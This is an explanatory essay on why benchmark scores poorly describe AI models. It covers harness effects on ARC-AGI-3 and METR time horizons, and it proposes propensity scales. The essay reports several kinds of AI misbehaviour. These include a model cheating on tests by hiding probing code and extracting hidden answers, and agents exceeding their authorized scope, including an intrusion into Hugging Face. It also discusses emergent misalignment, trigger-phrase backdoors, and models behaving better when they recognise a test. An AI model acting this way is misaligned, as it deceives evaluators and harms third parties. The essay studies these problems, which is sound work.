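Their percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence of validity that a paper presents may also be bad. ADeLe avoids some of these problems by rating what each item demands instead of relying on the benchmark's name, but it still depends on items that someone else selected.

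### One model in two harnesses

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
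| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and replaces long conversations with summaries, a process called compaction. Astra scored better with the Provider Adapter, and its best run there cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 in the Standard harness.

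Using the Provider Adapter instead of the Standard harness adds 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and 80 at low effort, so scores in one harness can't be calculated from scores in the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had made too, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model got that score in the Standard harness, where the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

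An earlier experiment helps to explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn, and eventually lost access to its early moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

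Either score could be taken as the model's ability, since neither harness contains solutions to the games and Astra had to find them in both cases. The Provider Adapter gives the closer comparison with people, because the human players in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

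The boundary between a model and its tools is hard to draw. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools. But preserved reasoning is also provided by software, so counting it as part of the model and a code interpreter as an extra is a reasonable choice rather than a fact about the model.

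For most purposes, an ability profile should describe a model in a named harness, and testers should measure again when the harness changes. Five models and four harnesses would then need 20 profiles instead of five. Defining a model's ability as its performance in the best possible harness makes sense for questions about risk, since someone may eventually build that harness. But testers can't know that they have found it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3 per cent could have been mistaken for a limit of the model until OpenAI changed two settings. The best score would also badly mislead a user whose own software discards the model's reasoning.

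### A time horizon that depends on the scoring

METR's time horizon is another measure that seems to describe a model alone. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR records how often the model completes each one and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t is

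P(t) = σ(β · log₂(h / t))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that h is not how long the model can run continuously.

Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 0.6. The model should then complete 65 per cent of four-hour tasks and 35 per cent of 16-hour tasks. It should complete 80 per cent of tasks that take about an hour and a half, and 99 per cent of tasks that take a little over two minutes. An employer therefore can't hand a day's work to a model with an eight-hour horizon and expect to get it back finished.

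The curve also depends on a rule for what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

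| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if they are discarded and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Discarding the cheats also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of its three estimates robust.

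Counting cheats as failures estimates how often the model will produce an acceptable solution if its behaviour doesn't change. Counting them as successes estimates how often the scoring program will accept its output. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. This is doubtful, because cheating raises a model's score most on tasks that it can't solve honestly.

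None of these figures directly measures the model's capability, because that would require it to attempt the tasks without cheating. The first and third figures roughly bracket it. Each attempt in which the model cheated would otherwise have succeeded or failed, so its horizon without cheating should lie between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270. Undetected cheating would make even the lower limit less reliable. A range this wide is of little use for prediction, and METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

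Better tests could narrow the range. Testers can fix the bugs and rerun the tasks, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. But if it does, the horizon depends partly on a model's tendency to cheat, which a list of abilities doesn't include.

### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Training a model for one task can also change its tendencies in ways that have little to do with that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, with examples including dangerous advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans.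 The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

In the controls, training on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code didn't have the effect either when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Only the request had changed, so the difference must come from what it implied about the assistant's behaviour. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

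A later OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), offers an explanation. A pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character. Someone who secretly plants security holes in code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training on such code strengthens the model's internal features for a toxic character, and these affect its answers on other subjects. When the researchers strengthened or weakened these features directly, the rate of misaligned answers rose or fell. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

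This is a transfer of conduct rather than ability. Two models could have the same levels on all 18 of ADeLe's ability scales even if only one would secretly put security holes in a customer's program. The rates of 20 and 6 per cent also show how much a measured tendency depends on the choice of questions, just as an average ability score does.

### Staying within authorized limits

Developers already test for some tendencies. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a test of whether a model will exceed the scope it was given when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI based the test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

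The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This shows that good conduct in one version is weak evidence about the next, even within one company's family of models, though advances in ability are much easier to count on. It doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, since the two sets of tests may have differed.

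A model that oversteps in none of 100 independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 per cent, or 300 cases in 10,000 tasks. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, but was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was so easy to see. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer bad tendencies, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

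### Scales for propensities

The best reply to all this is to add propensities to the profile. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes propensity scales from −3 to +3 that work much like ADeLe's. More of an ability normally helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In one example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15, but a very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

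Each item therefore has a band of suitable propensities, from l to u, and a model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The first σ falls when the propensity is too low and the second when it is too high. A raises the peak to 1, and a sets how steep the sides are, with larger values for narrower bands. With a band from −2 to 2 and the basic slope set at 1, a model with a propensity of 0 always succeeds, a model at 1 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and a model at 3 succeeds 17 per cent of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the usual curve for an ability, so one equation can cover both propensities and abilities.

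Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used easy questions, so that failures would reflect tendencies more than inability, and prompted each model towards one end of the scale or the other. The estimated propensity usually followed the prompt closely. This result is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it mostly shows that a model told to avoid risk will choose the cautious option. The estimates without such prompts are more informative. For example, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale.

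They also tested whether propensities improve predictions. The baseline was a random forest that used ADeLe's 18 demand ratings, and a second forest also used ratings of the propensities each item called for. Across six existing benchmarks, the added ratings made no significant difference to predictions for new items from benchmarks seen in training. For held-out benchmarks, they raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.0068).

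The gain is small and is less direct evidence than it seems. The forest's inputs included new descriptions of the items but not the models' measured propensities, so the result doesn't show that a propensity measured on one test predicts behaviour on another. The 12 models were also tested on the same six benchmarks, so the p-value is limited evidence about a seventh. Success still meant a correct answer, whereas the worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it would act without authorization.

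In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) published a larger set of scales in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, with rubrics for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness, need for power, altruism and conformity. One language model wrote 8,376 test items, each for a particular band of levels, and another rated the items without being given the intended bands. The rated band matched the intended one exactly on 30.5 per cent of items, and to within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent.

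These agreement figures don't establish that the rater can tell a mild bias from a strong one. The items used only six bands in equal numbers, three for each direction of bias, so a rater who recognised the direction but always chose the middle band of the three would agree exactly on 33 per cent of items and be within one level on all of them. Romero and colleagues present the figures only as a check of consistency and haven't yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities. None of the 28 scales is specifically about cheating on tests or exceeding one's authority.

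A more demanding test would measure several models' propensities on such scales, then use the results to predict how often each model oversteps its instructions when acting as an agent. The predictions would be checked on tasks and in a harness not used in the measurement.
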